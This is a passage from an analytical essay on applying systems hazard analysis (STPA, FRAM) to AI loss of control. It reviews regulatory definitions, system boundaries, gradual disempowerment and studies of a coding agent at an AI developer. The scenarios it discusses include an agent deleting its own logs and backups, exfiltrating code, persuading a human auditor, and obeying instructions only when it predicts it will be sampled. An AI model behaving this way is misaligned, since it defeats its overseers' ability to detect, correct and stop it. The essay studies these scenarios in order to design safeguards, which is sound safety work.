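Leveson and Thomas's definition of a loss can include loss of control or deception, provided that the stakeholders agree to count it as one. Guide 51's vocabulary leaves less room for either. Feakins and colleagues describe safety assurance as dealing with physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm.

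Whether self-government has value apart from its results matters most for gradual disempowerment. In an economy run by AI systems, everyone might be healthy and well off but unable to change how anything works. If people value self-government for its own sake, the loss has already happened. If it matters only for its results, an analyst who expects those results to stay good has no loss to connect to the hazard. An engineer has to ask the people affected what they find unacceptable, because studying the system can't settle the question.

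If "loss of control" names both the hazard and the loss, the analyst has nothing to trace between them. It is clearer to define the hazard as something operators cannot stop or undo, and the loss as people no longer being able to decide something that matters to them.

### The official definitions

Regulators and expert bodies have defined loss of control for their own purposes, and their definitions fall at different points between cause and loss.

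The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, refers to risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is close to a hazard, although a model is only one component of a system such as the coding agent. The Code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible sources of these risks, which makes them causes rather than hazards. The definition does not mention any resulting loss.

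Companies that sign the Code commit to risk modelling. The Code's definition of this, as quoted by Chin, involves "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, though the estimate may be qualitative. An analyst who traced false summaries to H-1 and then to L-2 would be doing much of the modelling the Code calls for.

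California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of behaviour, such as the model evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not define control. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, but it largely leaves the method of analysis to them.

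Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception entry doesn't require injury, so deception can be reportable before it leads to a loss, which is sensible if the purpose is to learn from near misses.

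*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* quotes the International AI Safety Report's 2025 definition, which covers AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This is also a system state, but a very late one. An agent that locks out its engineers until the next morning would not meet the definition, and neither would a stolen agent directed by the thief. On Gomez's view, the definition describes a loss. To prevent that state, an engineer needs to name an earlier one in which control can still be regained.

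### Which hazards should be on the list

Developers who know how to word a hazard still have to decide which hazards to write down. Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers should identify in a frontier AI system. Their example is goal misspecification, in which a system has the wrong goal. It is unclear whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage or a certain number of deaths, or whether it counts only if the system is superintelligent and scheming. It is also unclear who decides.

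Researchers are inconsistent about which hazards they consider. A 2024 paper on AI safety cases by Joshua Clymer and colleagues concentrates on catastrophes involving billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This excludes sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, which could amplify bias or cause psychological harm. Other researchers include a broader range of hazards.

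The stricter vocabulary removes part of this difficulty. The number of deaths is a property of the loss. A wrong goal is a cause, and it remains the same cause whether the company loses an afternoon's work or a billion dollars. A developer can therefore list small and large losses separately and trace the same hazard to both, without deciding how serious a fault must be to count as a hazard.

Who should define the losses is a harder question. Leveson and Thomas say that management, government regulations or customers may define them. Feakins and colleagues point out that in established industries, regulations and standards set many of the obligations from which engineers derive safety requirements. Frontier AI has no comparable body of standards, and many of the people a catastrophe would affect are neither managers nor customers of the company doing the analysis. A developer that defines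 the losses itself can leave out any it would rather not examine and still produce a well-formed list.

Analysts have one way to find hazards missing from their list. Leveson and Thomas tell them to consider adding a hazard if they find an unsafe control action that leads to none of those listed. For the coding agent, an engineer might notice that approving the agent's request to train a successor model seems dangerous, even though it changes no permissions, logs or backups. The engineer would then need to widen H-1 or add an H-2. This check works only if someone has thought of the request.

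## Where to draw the system boundary

H-1, in which the coding agent can make changes that its operators cannot halt or reverse in time, is defined for a system made up of the agent, the company's machines and the operators. An analyst who studied only the model could not state this hazard, because a model on its own has no operators or backups. If the analyst studied the whole economy instead, H-1 would be within scope, but they might never get to it.

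In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson says that an analyst can draw the boundary anywhere, but that the most useful place is around what the designers can control. For a chemical plant, the environment then includes the weather, how many people live nearby, and how well the town has prepared for a leak. The last two are largely up to local government, and they change over time. People move closer to a plant to be near their jobs, or because the land is cheap.

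Zoning laws and evacuation plans become possible controls if the analyst widens the boundary to include the town. Leveson wants someone to do this wider analysis before the detailed design starts, because a narrow boundary can make safety more expensive. Spacecraft designers, for example, might have to compromise their design to control a launch hazard that a different launch procedure would have removed.

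*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) allows analysts to narrow the boundary, for example by leaving out maintenance or bad weather, if they do so deliberately and consult people who know the system. They can widen it again if something important turns out to be missing. In the guide's example, a driverless machine carries goods around an industrial site, and its sensors and stop functions are assumed to work. That assumption is sensible for studying traffic on the site, but making it about a coding agent would remove H-1 before the analysis began.

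### Why a general-purpose model strains the rule

The hazards of an automatic door depend on where it is installed. Any automatic door can close on a person. In a building, it is also a hazard if the door won't open during a fire, and on a train, if it opens between stations. Leveson uses this example to argue that nobody can find a system's hazards by looking only at how its components behave. Testing a train door only for trapped fingers would not reveal that its requirements conflict, since the door must stay shut away from a platform but passengers must be able to get out in an emergency wherever the train is.

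The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know how each customer will use it, just as a door manufacturer might not know whether a customer runs a shop or a railway. One customer uses the model to write code, another uses it to summarise medical records, and a third will later think of a use the developer hasn't considered. The people who suffer the losses may have no dealings with the developer or its customers.

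It is also unclear how much of this the developer controls. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for dangerous uses and cut off customers. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can do neither. Leveson's rule would therefore put customers' uses partly inside the boundary in the first case and outside it in the second, even though the model is the same and could do the same harm.

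### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, based on its operational design domain. That concept comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf lists 17 broad areas of application, from law to conservation. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first working out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

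This approach captures harms that depend on the setting. In one of her examples, the images used to train a skin-cancer classifier under-represent some groups, so the classifier is more likely to miss cancers on skin that isn't white. The same gap in a program that sorts holiday photographs would be a much smaller problem. Her categories also cover people other than the end user, such as workers who may suffer lasting mental illness from labelling toxic material for a model's training.

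For the coding agent, a design domain might be "edits test code, while a reviewer is on duty, without access to logs or permissions". An engineer can check that description against what the agent does, and Khlaaf hopes design domains will help people understand how a system could escape its safety envelope. But writing the domain down doesn't keep the agent inside it, because the agent can still change permissions if its credentials allow it. The analyst therefore has to examine everything the agent can reach as well as what it is supposed to do.

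Separate assessments can also miss harms that add up across uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 companies use the same agent, and each correctly estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that it will lock their engineers out for a day. If the lockouts are independent, one of the companies has a lockout about every two years. If they all come from the same flaw in a model update, all 500 are locked out on the same day about once in a thousand years. Each company's figure is the same in both cases, so even 500 accurate assessments would not reveal which one applies. The difference matters a great deal if the companies include most of a country's banks. The second case is plausible because software failures are systematic.

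Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft certification is useful here because aviation deals with this problem by drawing a second boundary. Two aircraft can each be airworthy and still collide, so air traffic control defines its hazard for the pair, as two aircraft coming closer than the minimum separation. The controls can still interfere with each other. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an on-board collision-avoidance system and a ground controller gave the pilots conflicting instructions. The comparison with aviation therefore supports both Khlaaf's assessments of each use and a further analysis of how the approved systems interact.

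### One agent, three boundaries

Suppose the company with the coding agent also sells the underlying model to other businesses. An engineer asks the agent to free some disk space, and it deletes the logs of its own actions. An analyst will interpret this event differently depending on where they draw the system boundary.

| Boundary | Losses | Controllers | Feedback | What becomes visible | What vanishes |
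|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | None until someone uses it | The team that trains it | Test results | A tendency to delete files that look unused, which is a cause and not yet a hazard | Permissions, backups and the time people need to react |
| The developer | The company can no longer decide what runs on its own machines | Engineers, the safety team and the agent itself | Logs, alerts and code reviews | The agent can delete logs faster than anyone can intervene | Other companies that use the same model |
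| Society | Deaths; people can no longer decide how their institutions run | Legislatures, regulators, developers and the businesses that use the model | Incident reports, inspections and the press | Many essential services depend on one model and have no fallback | How long it takes to undo a particular change |

The boundary also affects which remedies an analyst considers. Someone who studies only the model will think of retraining it. Someone who studies the whole company may see that it is cheaper to store the logs where the agent can't delete them. A regulator could require hospitals and banks to keep a fallback, or to install model updates on different days, which no single company would have much reason to arrange.

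Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues chose the middle boundary in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Their system is the developer's organisation, and they treat society as a higher-level stakeholder harmed by the developer's outputs. For example, stolen code is a loss to the developer that could lead to the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous model, which is a loss to society. They fear that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements.

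A system bounded this way has identifiable controllers and commands. An engineer can shut down a running copy of the agent, send it instructions or change its permissions, and a security and safety team oversees both the engineer and the agent. Carlucci and colleagues could reconstruct this structure from companies' published documents and derive specific hazards from it. One is that the agent acts too fast for its overseers to detect a problem and intervene. Another is that the company depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown.

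The drawback of this boundary is that all six listed losses are losses to the developer: its intellectual property, its ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue, its legal compliance, and human control over its own infrastructure and code. Loss of life is not listed, so if the agent caused a fatal accident elsewhere, the deaths would count only through their effects on the company, such as a lawsuit or bad publicity. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their framing "appears to understate the stakes".

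But an analysis with a narrow boundary can still include losses outside it. Leveson draws the boundary of the chemical plant at its fence, although the people she wants to protect live outside it. The designers of a mission to an icy moon went further, listing losses that included harm to any organisms living there and interference that spoils another mission's data. An AI developer could likewise keep its own organisation as the system and add "people outside the company die" to its list of losses. This adds no controllers, so it shouldn't make the analysis much more diffuse.

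The developer would still be unable to control what happens when hundreds of its customers suffer the same failure at once. In Leveson's scheme, designers are responsible for the hazards they can control, including any that designers of a larger system have passed down to them as requirements. That works only if somebody analyses the larger system.

### Control structures as large as a country

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described hazardous industries as a stack of layers. The legislature is at the top, followed by regulators, companies, managers and the operators who run the process. Laws and instructions pass down the stack, and reports pass up. Leveson, who built on Rasmussen's work, argues that engineers can analyse a social system in much the same way as a machine, even if nobody deliberately designed the system.

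She and others at MIT tried this on a new safety authority at NASA, which investigators had recommended after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Their control structure included Congress and the White House. They found about 250 risks, including all of the roughly 100 in NASA's own analysis. But only a small share of the additional risks came from the wider boundary, and NASA may have considered and discarded some of the others. This is decent evidence that analysts can include a legislature in a control structure, but weak evidence that including one helps them find many more hazards.

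Drug regulation is a closer parallel to a widely used AI model. *Engineering a Safer World* describes Matthieu Couturier's analysis of the painkiller Vioxx, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in May 1999. In March 2000, its manufacturer, Merck, announced that in a trial Vioxx had doubled the risk of cardiovascular problems compared with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. In 2002, the FDA made Merck mention a possible link to heart attacks and strokes on the label, but it never ordered a placebo-controlled trial to settle whether Vioxx was causing them. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial meant to find a new use for it showed nearly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo. An FDA scientist's study associated Vioxx with more than 27,000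 heart attacks or deaths.

Couturier first checked whether someone was responsible for each safety requirement, and found no obvious gaps. The FDA, the drug companies and doctors were all supposed to watch for harmful side effects. This overlap helps if they share what they learn, but it can lead each to assume that another is dealing with the problem.

He then modelled the pressures on each of them. Merck spent part of its income from prescriptions on marketing, which led to more prescriptions. Reports of side effects should have slowed this cycle. However, doctors had written millions of prescriptions before the first severe side effects became known, and by then the drug was earning so much that Merck had strong reasons to resist a recall. In 2003 the drug brought in 11% of the company's revenue. The FDA was under pressure too, because it relied on fees from drug companies to pay for its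 reviews.

After the recall, the official reforms focused on the FDA. Couturier judged most of them useful and a few possibly counterproductive. He thought they left out too much, since doctors and companies would still face the same pressures. He recommended changes to nearly every part of the system.

The Vioxx analysis shows that a society-wide hazard can have a specific structural cause, in this case a delay in feedback. An analyst could look for similar delays in how regulators learn about failures of AI models. But Couturier had advantages that an analyst of AI catastrophe lacks. He worked after the recall, so he knew which product had done harm and what kind of harm to look for. Merck could also end sales of the drug by withdrawing it.

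### Harm that builds up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a catastrophe in which nobody has that kind of control. Most accounts of existential risk from AI involve a decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources. Kasirzadeh proposes that smaller harms could instead accumulate and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

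Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals can break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who distrust every source of information fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

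The scenario includes a triggering attack, but a sturdier society might have survived it. This fits Leveson's definition of a hazard rather well, with fragility as the state of the system and the attack as the worst-case condition around it. An analyst could write the hazard as "operators cannot restore power, payments and communications within a stated number of days after a coordinated attack". The operators could rehearse parts of that recovery without knowing who might attack or why. A similar hazard for loss of trust is much harder to write, because nobody knows how much trust a society needs in order to recover.

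Kasirzadeh considers the objection that such a process is too complex to track. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because acknowledging how harms interact lets people develop monitoring for compounding effects and critical thresholds. This is a good reason to attempt the monitoring, but it doesn't show that it would work. She leaves the threshold values to later research, so for now the people doing the monitoring would know roughly what to watch but not when to raise the alarm.

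Another objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies largely recovered.

For harms that accumulate, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. The Vioxx case suggests a weakness in this plan, because several bodies were already watching for side effects and the recall still came years after the warning signs. A controller must be able to affect a process as well as observe it, so the plan would also have to specify who may restrict an AI product when the harm comes from its interaction with ten others.

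Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of control across an economy or a government, is harder still, because it can happen without a shock. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and similar methods partly because these assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. An analyst using STPA can start with the people who can correct things now and examine what they would need to keep that ability.

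Suppose a tax office uses AI to process returns. The legislature changes a tax rule, the AI system applies it wrongly, and the staff who could have noticed have left. One hazard is "the office cannot carry out a lawful instruction that its AI system gets wrong", and the office could test for it by having staff process a sample of returns by hand. Automation also reinforces itself. It saves money, but the office then employs fewer people who understand the work, so returning to manual processing becomes more expensive and the office has more reason to automate.

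The harm from Vioxx eventually produced feedback that counteracted the cycle, because researchers could count patients' heart attacks. An AI system that processes returns correctly for ten years produces no such feedback, even while the office loses the ability to correct it. The office would have to create the feedback deliberately, for example by repeating the test by hand every year.

A legislature could order every tax office in the country to do this, or require companies to keep enough skilled staff to correct their AI systems. The boundary rule is harder to apply to competition between countries. If the analyst draws the boundary around one country, its rivals are part of the environment, and in the worst case they automate everything and pressure the country to follow. If the boundary takes in the whole world, the rivals are inside the system, but nobody can control that system as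 a designer would. Congress could give the FDA new powers after Vioxx, but no existing body has comparable authority over the world's economies. An analyst who repeated Couturier's first check at this scale would find safety requirements that nobody is responsible for.

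## What happened when hazard analysis was applied to loss of control

Researchers who have applied hazard analysis to loss of control have studied systems much smaller than the world economy. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, by Simon Mylius, examines one AI company whose research agent might smuggle out its code. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, covers a single AI system and the people who oversee it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues, is closest to the case of the coding agent because it examines an agent that writes code inside a typical AI developer.

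Rismani, Dobbe and Moon had earlier tested how well STPA suits AI in general. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), they applied it to a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. None of these systems involves loss of control in the disputed sense, but some of the problems the researchers found recur in the later studies.

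| Study | System | Material | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Three AI systems in medicine and art | Meetings, interviews, published papers | A guideline called PHASE for using STPA on AI |
| Mylius | One AI company, with the internet outside the boundary | A published sketch of a safety case | Causes for four unsafe control actions |
| Barrett and colleagues | One AI system in operation, with human overseers | Research on loss of control, and STPA's general list of causes | A table of prompts, tried on an invented case |
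| Carlucci and colleagues | A generic AI developer | Companies' safety documents, legislation, research | Eight hazards, 22 unsafe control actions, and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published record |

### Following one order that comes too late

An analyst can take the coding agent through all four steps of STPA. The first step, naming the losses and hazards, has already produced H-1, the changes that operators cannot halt or reverse in time. The hazard that Carlucci and colleagues follow furthest is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This could happen overnight if the company installed a stronger model and changed nothing else.

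In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback each controller gets. In Carlucci and colleagues' diagram, the agent takes orders from the engineer and the safety team, but it is also a controller because it changes the company's code. The safety team can stop a running copy of the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model.

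In the third step, the analyst goes through the commands and asks how each could create a hazard by being missing, harmful, mistimed or the wrong length. For an order to stop the coding agent, this might give:

- Nobody gives the order while the agent is deleting backups.
- Someone gives it while the agent is working normally, and it interrupts a transfer of data halfway.
- The order comes after the backups have gone.
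- An engineer suspends the agent but lets it restart before anyone has found the fault.

Carlucci and colleagues worked through seven commands this way. Some of the unsafe control actions they identified are less alarming than others, such as the agent not writing code when an engineer has given it a valid task.

The fourth step is to work out why each of these might happen. Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, sorts the explanations into four groups. The controller may make the wrong decision despite having good information, or may act on late or false information. A correct order may fail to get through, or may get through but not have the expected effect. For the late stop order, Carlucci and colleagues pick out two causes. Either the safety team sees the problem but company procedure delays the decision, or a warning exists but hasn't reached the team.

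An invented example shows why an analyst should look for both. Suppose the old model would take 40 minutes to delete every backup. Someone checks the alerts every 15 minutes and then needs 10 minutes to get a manager's approval to stop the agent, so the order comes after 25 minutes at worst, in time to save some of the backups. The new model would take only four minutes. With the same safeguards, the order could now come 21 minutes too late. Dropping the approval step would still leave it up to 11 minutes late, and keeping that step but watching the alerts continuously would leave it six minutes late. To stop the agent in time, the company has to shorten both delays or slow the agent down.

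Carlucci and colleagues include a safety constraint for agents that work faster than their overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The system must then slow the agent or hold back its output until the overseers catch up. Using published material, they estimate that a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes its work. Some tasks run for hours, so the harmful step may have happened long before the review.

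One step in their analysis is weak, though. In STPA, an unsafe control action is supposed to lead to the hazard, but a late stop order does not make the safeguards fall behind the model. In the example above, the order is late because the safeguards have already fallen behind. The stop order could itself count as a safeguard that is too slow to match the model, but it fits much better under another hazard on their list, that the agent outpaces its overseers. Their table doesn't connect the late order to that hazard, so an engineer who used the table to find everything that depends on reaction time would miss it.

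### Causes outside the model

Mylius started from a 2025 sketch of a safety case by Korbak and colleagues. In their scenario, a weaker model that the company trusts not to scheme checks the agent's work, and a human auditor inspects suspicious cases. Mylius assumed that somebody had already produced a list of 18 hazards and chose one, in which the agent sends sensitive data out of the company. Mylius then traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. Mylius picked these actions for variety and does not claim that they matter more than the rest.

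In one scenario, the safeguards team detects an attempt to steal code but delays the shutdown because the company wants urgent research finished. The team doesn't have the authority to insist, and it has come to believe that closer monitoring will be enough. In another, a software bug prevents a command from wiping the agent's memory between tasks, and nobody notices because the system can't confirm that the memory has gone. In a third, an agent persuades the human auditor to pass work that the auditor would otherwise have found highly suspicious. This can only happen if the agent can send the auditor persuasive text and the auditor is open to persuasion, so the company could work on either.

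Testing the model alone would not reveal that a manager might override the shutdown procedure. Mylius reasonably concludes that addressing such causes would strengthen the safety case. Finding them is weaker evidence that STPA identifies causes other methods miss. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so anyone looking for gaps would probably have found some. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

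Barrett and colleagues tried to make such causes easier to find. They went through the parts of a simple control loop: the overseer's rules for acting, the overseer's beliefs about the AI system, the system itself, and the channels that carry orders and feedback. For each part, they asked how an advanced AI system might contribute to a loss of control. An analyst can use the answers as prompts. For example, overseers may know that they should switch a system off but be unwilling to because their business depends on it. A government may relax a safety rule after a few years in which it avoided incidents only by luck. An AI system may refuse an order because it understands the situation better than the person who gave it.

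Carlucci and colleagues found a more mundane problem by reading what companies publish. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for examining a system when all the analyst has is a description of how it should operate. AI companies don't publish a single description of this kind, so they compiled one for a generic developer from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. Then they recorded who performs each control action, on what, and with what feedback. Four actions had no named owner:

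- maintaining the policy on what a deployed model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these jobs internally without saying so in public, but an outsider can't check. If the coding agent started deleting backups, the power to pause it would be of little use while the engineer and the manager each thought the other was responsible for the decision.

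Published work also describes the mechanisms that enforce rules better than it describes the people who write the rules. For example, a company may describe a filter that blocks commands missing from an approved list without saying who maintains the list. Reviewers then check changes one at a time, and nobody may notice that a hundred small additions have made the list far too permissive.

Another of their findings needs qualifying. They say the documents name someone who may expand a model's deployment, by allowing temporary use before a full audit, but nobody who may reduce it. Yet a table in their appendix gives the same safety executive decisions to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap therefore seems limited to models already in use, because the documents name nobody who can scale those back.

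### Safeguards that wear away

Some safeguards get worse through ordinary use, even though nobody gives a wrong order. Carlucci and colleagues looked for such safeguards using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst using FRAM describes work as a set of linked activities that each vary a little from day to day, then looks for ways acceptable variations could add up to an unacceptable result. The team's model has six activities, including writing software with the agent, reviewing its changes and setting policy, and they found four patterns.

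In the first pattern, small concessions accumulate. Engineers get exceptions to the permission rules, and someone deletes an alert that has never caught anything. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken the controls in the same direction, so safeguards that were supposed to back each other up let the same problems through. The second pattern is sudden. A new model arrives while the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one.

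In the third, reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's later work by the code and tests it wrote earlier. If the agent has a consistent blind spot, its tests will have the same one, and reviewers lose an independent check without anyone deceiving them. In the fourth, the agent attaches an explanation to its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent said, and may never check whether it does anything else.

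Carlucci and colleagues dropped two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality management. This is a good sign, because a method that never ruled out any worrying scenarios would not help in choosing between them.

Rismani and colleagues had already found a milder form of the sudden mismatch. The systems they studied could change through retraining, updates or wider use, and existing safeguards could lag behind. They consider this a type of loss scenario that analysts don't usually look for with traditional STPA, which is used for systems with fixed capabilities.

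They also found that an AI system can move up the control structure without any change to its software. The sepsis program is meant to advise doctors, who make the final decision. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the program's alerts, the program effectively controls them. This resembles a small, gradual loss of control, involving a simple statistical model with no aims of its own. An analyst can find this kind of change by checking who is allowed to overrule whom.

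In *From Silos to Systems*, the lead author studied the insulin system by meeting two researchers every month for eight months, one of whom had developed algorithms for insulin injection. For the image generators, she or he interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents instead, although FRAM is designed for observing how people actually do their jobs. Their four patterns are therefore plausible accounts of what might happen in a company whose staff follow the published procedures, and don't cover reviewers who skip steps.

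### When the agent works against its overseers

FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and none of their four patterns requires an agent with intentions. The deception scenarios have to come from STPA, whose analysts can ask why feedback might be false without assuming that everyone is honest.

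In an example from Barrett and colleagues, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any bombing they seem to be planning. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the agent's flags with other intelligence. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat.

Using their prompts, they arrived at a scenario in which an agent can predict which conversations the overseers will sample, and follows its instructions only in those. The overseers conclude that it works well and leave it alone. This deception scenario has a system, a loss, a dangerous state and a specific weakness in the feedback. It also suggests a control, which is to sample conversations in a way the agent cannot predict.

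Another scenario leads to the same hazard without any deception. The agent learns that certain patterns in the chats are better signs of a bomb plot than the overseers' keywords, and starts using them instead. The overseers notice that it is ignoring the keywords, order it to stop, and miss more threats as a result. An analyst who assumed that disobedience is always the dangerous part would recommend the wrong control here.

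Barrett and colleagues report that their framework was straightforward to apply, but they had written the prompts and invented the case themselves. They also set out to prevent only one loss, the bomb. They did not count lost privacy for the people whose chats the agency reads, though someone who had been put under surveillance by mistake might have. As a result, an agent that gives privacy too much weight appears in the analysis only as a cause of missed threats.

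Their control loop is deliberately simple. It leaves out groups of AI agents working together, people who want to subvert the controls, and the managers and regulators above the overseers. They assume the AI system exists and do not try to settle whether anyone should train or deploy it.

Barrett and colleagues say that there can be no evidence yet that the approach would work for AI systems far more capable than their overseers. As an analogy, they note that analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively much more capable. They concede that AI systems may differ in their speed and in the scale on which they can deceive. Another difference seems at least as important. Employees want different things, so if some plot against the chief executive, others may report it, but thousands of copies of one model might have no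 such disagreements.

### Why not use the older methods?

Carlucci and colleagues considered several established methods and set them aside. In a fault tree, an analyst starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part could fail and what would follow. Carlucci and colleagues object to both methods because a system can be dangerous while every part works, as Moerdijk illustrates. They also object to the fault tree's reliance on a triggering event.

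They rejected HAZOP, the method whose users missed the design flaw at the fertilizer plant, for a different reason. HAZOP requires a process with well-defined stages and a clear intention for each. A chemical plant has these, but a coding agent may choose its own steps and may be working against its operators. They also decided against multiplying probabilities along a chain of events because they had no usable figures for loss of control.

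These are decent reasons for trying STPA first, but they don't show that the older methods would have found nothing, because Carlucci and colleagues didn't run them for comparison. An engineer could put "nobody reads the alert within four minutes" into a fault tree, and FMEA might well find the faulty memory reset that Mylius describes. The complaint about adversaries also applies to FRAM, which Carlucci and colleagues kept.

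### Requirements and predictions

The late stop order and the predictable sample count against critics' claim that nobody can describe loss of control or deception as a hazard. Each example has a definite system and a cause that someone could remove. But none of the three studies of loss of control covers a society-wide case, so critics can still say that the method can't analyse extinction.

The analyses also produce requirements that a company or regulator could act on. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report regularly how many exceptions to the permission rules exist and how old they are, how long people take to act on an alert, and whether reviewers can keep up with the code agents write. An auditor could see from these figures whether safeguards were weakening, which is impossible to tell from a policy document. Some of the details could help an attacker, so the researchers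 recommend publishing summaries and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence.

They don't say which requirements matter most. They think estimates of severity and likelihood based on public documents would give a false impression of precision, so they leave the ranking to people with access to a company's records. Mylius suggests starting with the hazards that concern stakeholders most, which is practical, but stakeholders still have to decide which hazards those are. These studies therefore offer little help to a company that can fix only five things this year and has to choose among the candidates they identify.

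Carlucci and colleagues say that people working from the same sources could plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, as with any similar qualitative method. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they then verified, and a separate instance to group them into about 30 types. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. This is slightly awkward because one of the hazards they identify is that the system under evaluation influences the criteria for evaluating it. Mylius is more positive about using language models this way, because STPA divides the work into small tasks that a model can do and a person can check.

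A harder test is whether the analyses predict anything. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that their hazards and patterns occur in practice, but a company could check several of them. If exceptions to its permission rules pile up for a year and nobody withdraws any, its controls are drifting in the way the paper describes. To test the effect of the agent's explanations, the company could plant errors in some code, then give half the reviewers only the code and the other half the code with an explanation. If the first group caught more of the errors, that would show that the explanations made reviewers miss errors, at least in that company.

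As evidence that STPA is worth the effort, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to a service's reliability. Google concluded that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The modest effort is encouraging, but Google made this judgement in hindsight about a conventional service, so it can't show that STPA would anticipate an agent that misleads its overseers.

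Mylius proposes a similar pilot at an AI company. One or two people would apply STPA to a single threat model, using accurate details from the staff who know the system, and compare the results with the hazards the company had already found by its usual methods. They would also record the cost of the exercise. The company could make the pilot more informative by sealing the list of loss scenarios and comparing it a year later with the incidents and near misses that had occurred since. It would be evidence against the method if the list missed most of them, or if it was so long that almost any incident would match something on it.

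## Calculating the probability of an event that has never happened

Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards because they lacked sound estimates of likelihood, a problem engineers in other industries have often had. Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* summarises a 2011 paper in which Raymond Freeman collected 13 ways of estimating the frequency of a catastrophe that has not yet occurred. The simplest methods use the record of operation without the catastrophe, while others model it as a combination of smaller failures that people have seen.

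### What a clean record can support

Suppose the coding agent has finished 3,000 tasks without locking out its engineers. If each task has the same chance *p* of a lockout, independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tasks, that is about 1 in 1,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, if they have done it more than 30 times.

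For the agent, 3/*n* is one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 3,000 clean tasks in a row would be less than 5%. An agent that does 100 tasks a day completes 3,000 in a month, and the company still can't rule out an average of one lockout every ten days.

Even this modest bound holds only while the trials stay alike. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The operating record may show no failures because no user ever entered that combination. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures despite that record.

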